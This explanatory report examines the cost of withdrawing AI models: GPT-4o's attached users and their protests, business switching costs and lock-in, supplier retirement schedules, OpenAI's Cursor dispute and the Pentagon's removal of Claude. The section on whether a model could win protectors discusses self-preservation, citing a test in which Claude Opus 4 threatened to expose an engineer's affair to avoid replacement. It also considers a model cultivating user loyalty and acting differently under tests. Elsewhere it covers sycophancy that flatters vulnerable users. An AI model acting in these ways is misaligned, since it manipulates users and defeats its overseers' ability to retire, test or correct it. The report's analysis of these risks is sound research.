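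Independent researchers lack access to OpenAI's logs, so Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts instead. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* covers 137,154 posts from the site's main ChatGPT community, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about programming and other everyday uses became rarer as the technology lost its novelty, but posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

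The timing is consistent with GPT-4o being unusually easy to bond with, but doesn't prove it. People post selectively, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. Even so, Dai and colleagues' proposed monitoring method would have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged a problem. A developer that monitored attachment this closely could act while fewer people were attached.

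Dai and colleagues also point to an OpenAI study in which only 1.9% of messages were about companionship or social and emotional matters. They argue that frequency of use is a poor guide to its impact. Someone may send hundreds of messages about spreadsheets and a few about a divorce, and the messages about the divorce may be why they would fight to keep the model.

### Were the newer models less empathic?

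Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in March 2026 by comparing GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They sent every model the same ten messages in each conversation and ran each conversation five times. Another AI system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

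The table gives the average scores for four of them. "Crisis detection" means recognizing that someone may be in danger, "advice safety" means avoiding harmful advice and leaving some questions to professionals, and "boundary safety" means keeping an appropriate relationship between user and AI.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
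| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy and boundary safety were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting crises but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The gap in crisis detection was widest at particular moments, such as when a scripted 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In another script, a lonely retiree gradually came to depend on the chatbot, and GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply.

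The study has important weaknesses. The scoring system belongs to a company founded by one of the researchers, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human experts. The study tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that many protesters complained about. And if it used a dated API snapshot of GPT-4o, that was not the version they missed.

Even without these problems, the test would have missed much of what users lost. Each conversation lasted only ten turns, with no memory of earlier chats and no familiar persona. A model without that history might respond just as empathically and still not replace the one users knew. The study is evidence against the claim that newer models respond less empathically in general, but it does not show that the protesters imagined their loss.

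Keeman and Keeman suggest that users became attached to GPT-4o because its replies varied more and users remembered the best ones. Their own results make this doubtful, because o4-mini's empathy varied even more but it inspired no comparable movement. They reply that few consumers talked to o4-mini, which may be true but leaves the explanation untested.

### The argument that attachment and danger go together

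Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People often like to be agreed with, so this training can reward sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. Sycophancy can make users feel understood and keep them coming back, but it can also seriously harm users who are delusional or looking for approval to stop taking medication.

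If so, the version that most needs to be withdrawn could also have the most determined defenders. Some of them would be people it was harming, because someone whose false beliefs a chatbot keeps confirming may see it as the only one who understands them. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher who similarly warned that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

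In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model's answers became so flattering and agreeable that the company rolled back the update after about a week. No campaign kept that version available. At first sight, this is a counterexample to a simple version of the argument, in which more flattery means more resistance, because the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o should then have been the hardest to withdraw.

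The rollback was easy for two reasons. Users had known the flawed version for only days, so few could have built a history with it. The rollback also returned them to the GPT-4o they already knew, so they did not have to give up a companion. The episode suggests that a developer can easily withdraw a flawed version if it acts quickly and has a familiar one to restore.

A model that flattered users less obviously might also attract less criticism and stay in service long enough for people to become attached to it. That would fit Dai and colleagues' finding that emotional posts had been rising for almost a year before the April update made GPT-4o's behavior a public issue. But they measured what users wrote, not how sycophantic each version was, so this link is still a guess.

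There is better evidence that GPT-4o handled sensitive conversations worse than its successor. OpenAI had mental health clinicians compare GPT-4o's answers with those of the October 2025 version of GPT-5 in conversations chosen to be difficult. The newer model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers in conversations about emotional reliance and 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose the test and was promoting the new model, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Still, the findings are consistent with Keeman and Keeman's results on crisis detection.

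The August version of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, met OpenAI's standard about half the time on an automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 97% for the October version. So it is unclear how much safer attached users would have been if OpenAI had refused to bring GPT-4o back in August.

The most serious allegations about GPT-4o are in lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI designed it to foster psychological dependence. The seven lawsuits filed in November involve other deaths and people who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. The complaints contain only what the plaintiffs hope to prove, so they are not evidence that attachment and harm had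 the same cause.

They do show that a harmful model produces opponents as well as defenders, which the argument leaves out. Bereaved families can sue, while defenders who protest mostly sign petitions.

Roon, an OpenAI staff member, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a post and later deleted it. An aligned model behaves as its developers intend and in people's interests. The quoted remark gave no reason for thinking that GPT-4o fell short of this, so it adds little to the published tests.

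### Replies to the argument

Many people benefit from these relationships. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts, along with causal evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness. Someone who defends a model because it helped them through a bad year may be right that it was good for them. If so, withdrawing the model would take something valuable from them, even if it protected others.

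Attachment alone does not show that anyone was manipulated. People grow attached to dogs, for example, without being manipulated by them. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users expected to mourn losing their Replika less than losing a pet but more than losing a favorite brand. Keeman and Keeman's results offer a little evidence that GPT-4o's users were not manipulated, because it scored as well as the newer models on keeping appropriate boundaries and better on avoiding unsafe advice. However, the study did not score sycophancy separately.

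The third reply is that OpenAI did retire GPT-4o in the end, so attachment delayed the withdrawal but did not prevent it.

Users can also influence later models. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced a version of ChatGPT whose personality could behave "more like what people liked about 4o", for users who wanted that. OpenAI may well have separated the warmth from the flattery. If it did not, the hazard could persist in the new version even after GPT-4o was retired, and measuring how long GPT-4o stayed available would not reveal it.

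The evidence for a link between how dangerous a model is and how attached its users become is suggestive but thin, and comes mostly from GPT-4o and a few companion apps. A proper test would compare many models, measuring how sycophantic each one is, how attached its users become and how strongly they resist its removal. Nobody appears to have done this.

### Whether a model could be trying to win protectors

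A model may win defenders without intending to. If training rewards answers that people like, the model will tend to be likable, and people tend to defend what they like. A model that intended to win defenders would instead choose its answers because they made users more likely to resist its withdrawal.

A model that is warm because of ordinary training and one that encourages attachment to avoid being retired could look the same in an ordinary chat. One way to tell them apart would be to let a model learn that its developer plans to retire it and see whether it becomes more affectionate or starts urging users to protest. The studies of GPT-4o could not detect this, because Lai and Wu analyzed posts by users and none of Keeman and Keeman's 14 scenarios was about the model's retirement. The protests are therefore evidence that GPT-4o affected its users, and ordinary training is enough to explain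 that effect.

In artificial tests, models have acted to prevent their own replacement. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company that planned to replace it, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a model might intentionally cultivate users' loyalty to avoid being replaced. But threatening one person in an invented scenario is very different from cultivating the loyalty of thousands of real users over months.

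Companies can also foster attachment deliberately, even when their models have no such intent. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Reuters for *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) that the company had encouraged sexual role-play once it realized this could bolster subscriptions. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, disputed that it had lured users with promises of sex. If Rodichev is right, Replika fostered attachment to make money and then found it hard to undo.

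A developer trying to withdraw a model has to deal with the protests whatever caused them, but the cause matters more for preventing the next case. A developer can reduce an unintended effect by changing what training rewards and then checking that the new model flatters less. Such checks would be less reliable for a model that was trying to win protectors, because it might behave differently when it detected a test.

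## What makes it costly for a business to replace a model?

Businesses build software and working routines around a model, though they seldom grow attached to its personality. When they replace the model, they have to redo part of that work. How much they redo depends largely on whether they move to the same supplier's next model or to a rival's.

### What a firm builds around a model

An online retailer might use a customer-service agent, a program that lets a model take actions as well as write, to answer questions about orders and issue small refunds. With every customer message, the retailer's software sends the model a prompt containing several pages of instructions on refund policy, tone and when to call in a human. Staff add a line each time the model gets something wrong. Many of these lines correct mistakes specific to that model, and may have no effect on another model or make it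 perform worse.

The retailer also has a test suite of a few hundred past conversations, with notes on what a good answer contains. It can reuse these tests with any model, but somebody has to read the new model's failures and fix them. If the retailer has paid to fine-tune the old model on its own transcripts, it has to abandon the tuned version and train another model on them.

The agent looks up orders and pays refunds by calling tools, which are small programs the retailer has connected to the model. Suppliers use different methods for calling tools, and a supplier sometimes changes its own method. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra to customers who lose GPT-5 mini, but Terra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer interface, according to TecAdmin's technical blog post *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers still on the older interface have to rewrite the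 part of their software that handles tool calls.

The supplier may also store the retailer's documents and past conversations. The text is usually easy to export, but the retailer has to rebuild any search index that the supplier's software made from it. Before customer data goes to a new supplier, the retailer's security and legal staff have to check where that supplier keeps the data and who can see it. Finally, the service staff have to relearn which of the agent's answers need checking.

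The table puts a price on each part. The figures are invented to show how the calculation works and don't describe any real firm.

| Part of the work | Same supplier's next model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Running tests and fixing failures | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| New fine-tuned version | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Tools | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Stored documents and conversations | $0 | $8,000 |
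| Security and legal approval | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Staff training | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Running the old and new models side by side | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $110,000 |

In these figures, depending on a version costs $50,000, and depending on a supplier costs another $60,000. Real firms' costs will vary widely. A firm that only uses a model to summarize documents may have a short prompt, no tools and almost nothing to redo. Wu cites a 2002 study by Chen and Hitt, which found that switching costs varied substantially among online stockbrokers, even though they sold much the same service.

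### When switching pays

A firm that cares only about money should switch when the gains from the new model, discounted to today's value, exceed the switching cost:

G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + … + G/(1 + r)ᵀ > S

S is the switching cost, G is the gain per month, r is the monthly discount rate and T is the number of months the gain lasts. Suppose the rival's model would save the retailer $10,000 a month in fees and staff time, and the discount rate is 1% a month. Over 12 months, the savings are worth about $112,600 today, slightly more than the $110,000 it would cost to switch. Over six months, they are worth only $58,000, so the retailer should keep its current model.

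The advantage of switching to another supplier's better model lasts only until the firm's current supplier offers one just as good. When suppliers release new models every few months, a firm may sensibly wait for its own supplier's next one. Fast progress therefore gives firms a reason to change versions often but weakens the case for changing suppliers.

If the supplier retires the old model, the retailer has to spend $50,000 even if it stays. Switching to the rival then costs only $60,000 more than staying, which the retailer would earn back in seven months instead of 12. This assumes that the rival's model is still worth $10,000 a month more to the retailer than the supplier's next model. If the next model closes half of that gap, earning the money back takes 13 months.

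### Increasing returns and the QWERTY dispute

The gain also depends on how many others use each model. A product often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because engineers learn to work with it, other companies make add-ons for it and users share advice. Economists call this increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how it can let one technology take over a market, partly by luck.

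In a hypothetical market, half of all firms prefer supplier A and half prefer supplier B. A firm gets 10 points of value from the supplier it prefers and 6 from the other, plus 1 point for every firm that has already chosen the same supplier. Firms arrive in random order, and each chooses once. At first, each firm chooses the supplier it prefers. But if A gets five firms ahead by chance, a firm that prefers B gets one more point of value by choosing A. Every later firm then chooses A, which widens its lead.

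In Arthur's model, one technology is certain to pull ahead eventually, but nobody can predict which. The winner may be the one that serves everyone less well in the long run, because early adopters consider only their own benefit.

The keyboard is the most famous real example of lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout survived because typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use. He called investment in these skills quasi-irreversible because a typist could not easily convert skill in one layout into skill in another. David thought the rival Dvorak layout was better, citing US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

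Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's study badly controlled and suspected that August Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, had been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, retraining typists on Dvorak worked no better than giving QWERTY typists more practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why employers would have passed up an investment that paid for itself in ten days. Their objection makes the keyboard a poor example of lock-in to an inferior product, though it doesn't refute Arthur's mathematics.

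A firm that stays with its AI supplier may be locked in, or the alternatives may not be enough better to justify the work of switching. Counting the firms that stay doesn't show which reason applies. It would help to know how many of them would choose a different supplier if they were starting again.

The firms in Arthur's example choose once, whereas a business that uses a closed model has to choose again whenever the supplier retires it. An early lead is worth less if customers regularly have to redo part of their work anyway.

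### What surveys show about switching

The best-known figures on switching come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at startups and larger companies. It reports that over the previous year, 11% had switched suppliers, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had done neither.

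Few of these firms seem to have been attached to a particular version, unlike the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users in the survey had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. Most of this switching was voluntary, since Anthropic did not announce Sonnet 3.5's retirement until August 2025.

The 11% looks more like supplier lock-in, but the market as a whole moved much faster than that. According to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, Menlo put OpenAI's share of the enterprise market at 50% in 2023 and 25% in mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%. OpenAI lost its early lead, whereas in Arthur's example a lead that large would have settled the market.

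OpenAI lost market share even though few customers switched, partly because the market grew. Menlo estimated that yearly enterprise spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion between November 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI's share was 34% in Menlo's 2024 report, as quoted on Willison's blog (2024). If these shares apply to spending, customers were paying OpenAI about $1.2 billion a year at the start of that period and $2.1 billion at the end. A supplier can thus lose share without losing customers when new projects go to competitors and existing ones stay.

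Many firms also use several suppliers at once. AIwire (2025) reported that teams were mixing models according to price, performance and task. A firm can then shift work between suppliers without dropping either one. If a model is later withdrawn, the firm can cope more easily because it has already approved a second supplier and connected its software to it, though any particular task may not be ready to move.

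*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a later survey of chief information officers by another venture capital firm, a16z, suggests that switching costs are rising and that this strengthens the suppliers large companies adopted early. Many of OpenAI's customers were still running older models, often because these "work well enough." Those customers would have a reason to stay even if switching were easy, so their staying is weak evidence of lock-in. The survey also left out AI coding startups, which may change models more readily than large companies do.

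Both surveys come from investors with a stake in the market, and a sample of 150 technical leaders cannot represent businesses in general. The surveys also record what firms did when they were free to keep their current model, and a firm that never switches by choice might still be able to switch in a month if it had to.

### How well prompts travel, and what makes switching cheaper

The retailer might find that its carefully written prompt works much worse on another model. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and colleagues changed only details such as spacing and punctuation in prompts. These changes moved one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and a format that suited one model was often a poor choice for another.

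Even a new version from the same supplier can break working software. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which made the answers fail when run unedited. A firm could have removed the marks with a few lines of its own code. An untested replacement can therefore cause severe losses even when the problem is easy to fix once someone notices it.

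These results come from models several years old, and the 76-point figure is an extreme case. Companies in the a16z survey said that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, needed less prompt engineering. If so, prompts should now transfer between models more easily, though the survey did not test that.

Common interfaces reduce the programming work. Several suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and routers such as OpenRouter let a customer send requests to many companies' models through one connection. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, standardizes how models connect to tools, so the retailer could connect its refund system once and use it with models from all three.

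Of the costs in the table above, a router would mostly lower the cost of moving the tools. The firm would still have to check whether the new model interprets the refund policy correctly, retrain staff and approve the supplier's handling of customer data. It can also become dependent on the router.

### Retirement schedules

Suppliers regularly force their business customers to change versions. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its removal from the API for 11 December 2026, 16 months later. Anthropic has shortened its notice periods from about six months for the models it deprecated in the first half of 2025 to 60–62 days for each one it has deprecated since December 2025. An undated version of its policy promised six months' notice in most cases, instead of the present 60 days, and said each model would stay available until a stated date at least a year after launch.

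For simple software, replacing a model may require only a new model name, but often other small changes are needed. For instance, GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" setting for how long it should reason, but its replacements do not. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a customer changes the setting that controls how much the answers vary.

Replacing a model can also change running costs. TecAdmin lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $2 per million of output. The recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5. A firm that uses a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month would pay $2,000 instead of $650. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost only $200, but the firm would have to run tests to find out whether it is good enough for the job.

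TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to redirect requests for two retiring Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones automatically from 1 December 2026. The customer's software keeps running, but its answers, speed and costs may change. A firm would notice if its requests returned errors, but with a redirect, a firm that missed the announcement could run an untested model for weeks without knowing it.

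Some firms have to replace a model because a developer they may never have dealt with retires it. Make, a service for automating office tasks, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Users had to find each affected step and choose another model.

Firms that paid for fine-tuning can lose more. When OpenAI withdrew an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, customers' fine-tuned versions of it kept working, but OpenAI now retires fine-tuned models along with their base models. It is also closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in stages, and even active customers cannot train new models there after 6 January 2027. One customer asked in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether the money spent on fine-tuning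 GPT-4.1 mini would then be wasted. The customer keeps the training examples but will have to take them to another supplier or try to get the same results with a prompt.

OpenAI has also withdrawn some of the software around its models. It gave customers a year to leave the Assistants API, an interface for building agents, before its planned shutdown in August 2026. Its services for storing prompts and running tests are due to end on 30 November 2026. Customers who kept their prompts and tests in their own systems do not have to move them.

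OpenAI announced in March 2026 that API access to its video model Sora 2 would end in September, and it recommended no replacement. Customers who still needed generated video had to find another supplier.

OpenAI has not always kept to its shutdown dates. In September 2025 it scheduled one early version of GPT-4 Turbo to shut down on 26 March 2026, but its April 2026 announcement gave a new date of 23 October for the same version. OpenAI gave no reason for the apparent seven-month delay, and customers not being ready is only one possible explanation. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have together retired dozens of models that businesses were using, which would be hard to explain if version lock-in among firms were strong.

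### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

A supplier can also cut off a single customer. Cursor is a code editor whose users can choose among AI models from several companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, during which Cursor would keep access to existing models but get no new ones.

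Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic. Anthropic, whose models Cursor also offered, promised to increase the computing power for those models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

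Users who preferred OpenAI's models could still pay OpenAI directly and enter their own API key, or install OpenAI's coding extension in the editor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* noted that an API key would work for chat and agent tasks but not for features such as autocomplete and background agents. Using a key would also mean a separate bill.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the deal gave the editor all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, the most capable. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for how customers use its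 models and their output, but did not describe those protections. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

OpenAI probably did not change course because its customers were too dependent to cut off. If Truell's 5% was right, most of Cursor's users would hardly have noticed a cutoff, and the rest had alternatives. OpenAI has cited only the new protections and technical progress as reasons. Clubic relays speculation by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX wanted to protect an expensive purchase. In that case, the supplier's need for its customer mattered at least as much as the reverse.

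Cursor was well protected because its product had offered rival models from the start. A company that had built the same editor on OpenAI alone would have had 76 days to negotiate for a replacement, connect it and test it. Losing access to future models would still have hurt Cursor over time, since developers who wanted the newest ones could have moved to another editor.

### Where lock-in is strongest

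Version lock-in appears to be weak for ordinary firms. They often switch within weeks when a better model comes out, and suppliers make them upgrade every year or two anyway. The exceptions are firms that have fine-tuned a model or that need exactly the same output every time, such as a game developer whose artwork has to match.

Supplier lock-in is harder to judge, because a firm that stays may be satisfied with its supplier. Lock-in is probably modest for a firm that only sends text to an API and keeps its prompts, tests and data in its own systems. It gets stronger as the firm hands more of these to the supplier. a16z's finding that switching costs are rising may reflect the move from simple chat to agents with many tools.

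Lock-in should be strongest where approval is slow, as in hospitals, banks and defense. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is the most prominent example. In these sectors, time is as much of an obstacle as money. For example, a bank can afford a second security review but may not be able to finish one in a week.

When a firm buys finished software, the software maker often chooses the model and can replace it for thousands of customers at once. Those customers may depend little on the model's supplier but still be locked into the application. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that $19 billion of the $37 billion companies spent on generative AI in 2025 went to applications rather than to models and other infrastructure.

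The total cost of a withdrawal can be large even if no single firm is badly locked in. If 20,000 firms each had to spend the $50,000 in the example above, they would spend $1 billion in total. The developer would pay almost none of that directly, which makes it easier to withdraw the model. However, the withdrawal would give every customer a reason to compare rivals, so the developer would have a commercial motive to provide notice and a good replacement.

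In an emergency, the firms would not have time to test a replacement properly. The retailer's $50,000 pays for weeks of testing, and if its model were withdrawn overnight, it would have to choose between an untested model and human staff it may no longer employ. A firm that keeps a second supplier's model connected and tested pays some of the switching cost in advance, and could switch the same day.

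## How long did it take when governments ordered a model withdrawn?

Governments have occasionally ordered a model withdrawn. Unlike surveyed customers, who were free to keep their model, the users in these cases did not choose when to leave, so the cases are rough natural experiments. They give some idea of how much time users needed and what they lost.

The longest case began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon, which had no second supplier ready for its classified work, had six months to comply and took a little over seven. By contrast, when the government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic cut off every user the same day.

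### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Anthropic cleared the Pentagon's security checks for classified networks in late 2024, before any other AI company. The military began using its models in 2024, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, or in March 2025, according to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Either way, some staff had used Claude for about a year or more when the order came.

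Much of this use went through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the defense company Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to find and sort satellite images, drone footage and other data. The BBC's sources said Claude and other language models then processed the data, for example to identify possible military targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

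Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in March that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. A source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes.

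Withdrawing Claude was slow because staff had to disconnect it from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

The Pentagon's leaders were already uneasy about relying on Claude. Fortune (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on the "whoa moment" when they saw how dependent they might be on one software provider. The appeals court that later sided with the Pentagon took seriously a similar worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Dependence on a supplier can therefore give a customer a reason to leave while also making it hard to leave.

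### An order with six months to comply

The dispute was about contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump announced the ban about an hour before a Pentagon deadline for Anthropic to give in, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

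The formal notices followed on 4 March. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the designation applied "effective immediately." But the military could keep using Claude for six months. The Pentagon was relying on Claude in a war even though it had declared Anthropic a threat to national security.

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. A federal judge in California struck down one designation on 27 August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October,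 and the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) still treated the rehearing as undecided.

Even six months looked too short for some systems. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* describes an internal memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, that allowed exemptions beyond the deadline. A unit could request one only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security and had "no viable alternative". It also needed senior leaders to approve its plan for reducing the risk.

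This meant the users who depended most on Claude could keep it longest. But the memo also prioritized removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. These two rules conflict when a system is highly sensitive and cannot run without the model. If a model were withdrawn over a dangerous defect, such systems would be the hardest to deal with.

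Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who specializes in government contracts, said that most vendors would find it very hard to show that nothing in their supply chain came from Anthropic. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. This is consistent with the idea that having a second supplier makes an abrupt withdrawal much less disruptive, though it doesn't prove that Lockheed's transition went smoothly.

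### Delay and work in Excel

On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a story that Military Times carried. Some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official said that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this," but called the change wasteful.

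The same official said staff now did some of Claude's work by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers had also lost Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as connect a new model.

Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon says it finished the whole move in just over seven months. His estimate may have been too pessimistic, or it may have described the normal process while the Pentagon rushed its replacements. The Pentagon controls its own approvals, so it could presumably speed them up if its leaders made it a priority. Faster approvals might mean less thorough checks, which matters if a withdrawal is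 meant to make a system safer.

### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

On 10 September, two weeks after the six months ran out, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would be done by the end of September. He did not say whether the 90% was a share of systems, users, requests or something else. The last tenth may have contained the hardest cases.

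On 5 October the BBC cited several people familiar with the matter who said the Pentagon had still been using Claude the previous week for research, intelligence work and military operations against Iran. When the BBC asked about this, an official replied that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson said the same to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

The BBC's sources also said that Claude had been part of Maven, and several named Maven as one of the ways staff used Claude. This seems to conflict with Michael's claim that Maven had switched months earlier, but the BBC's report doesn't clearly say that Claude was still running inside Maven in late September. The accounts could both be true if Maven had switched by then and staff were still using Claude elsewhere. The public evidence doesn't settle when Maven switched, because most of the BBC's sources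 were anonymous and Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the move as nearly finished.

If Claude was still in use in the last days of September and gone by 5 October, the whole withdrawal took about 213 to 220 days from Trump's order. That is slightly longer than the 190 days between OpenAI's first and second removals of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Pentagon missed its deadline by more than a month, and the BBC could not establish why.

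The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude entirely even by October. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post, quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He may have meant that the Pentagon still used Claude for something else, or he may have been speaking loosely in a live interview. In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter for the whole government. If the Pentagon kept Mythos or granted exemptions for other uses, its use of Anthropic's models had not completely "ceased".

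### What the Pentagon lost

The evidence of what the Pentagon lost is anecdotal. Staff lost workflows and agents they had built, and some spent time on work that Claude used to do. Kahn also worried that people who had learned over months where Claude tended to go wrong might keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the danger of trusting the machine too much to be greatest early in the transition.

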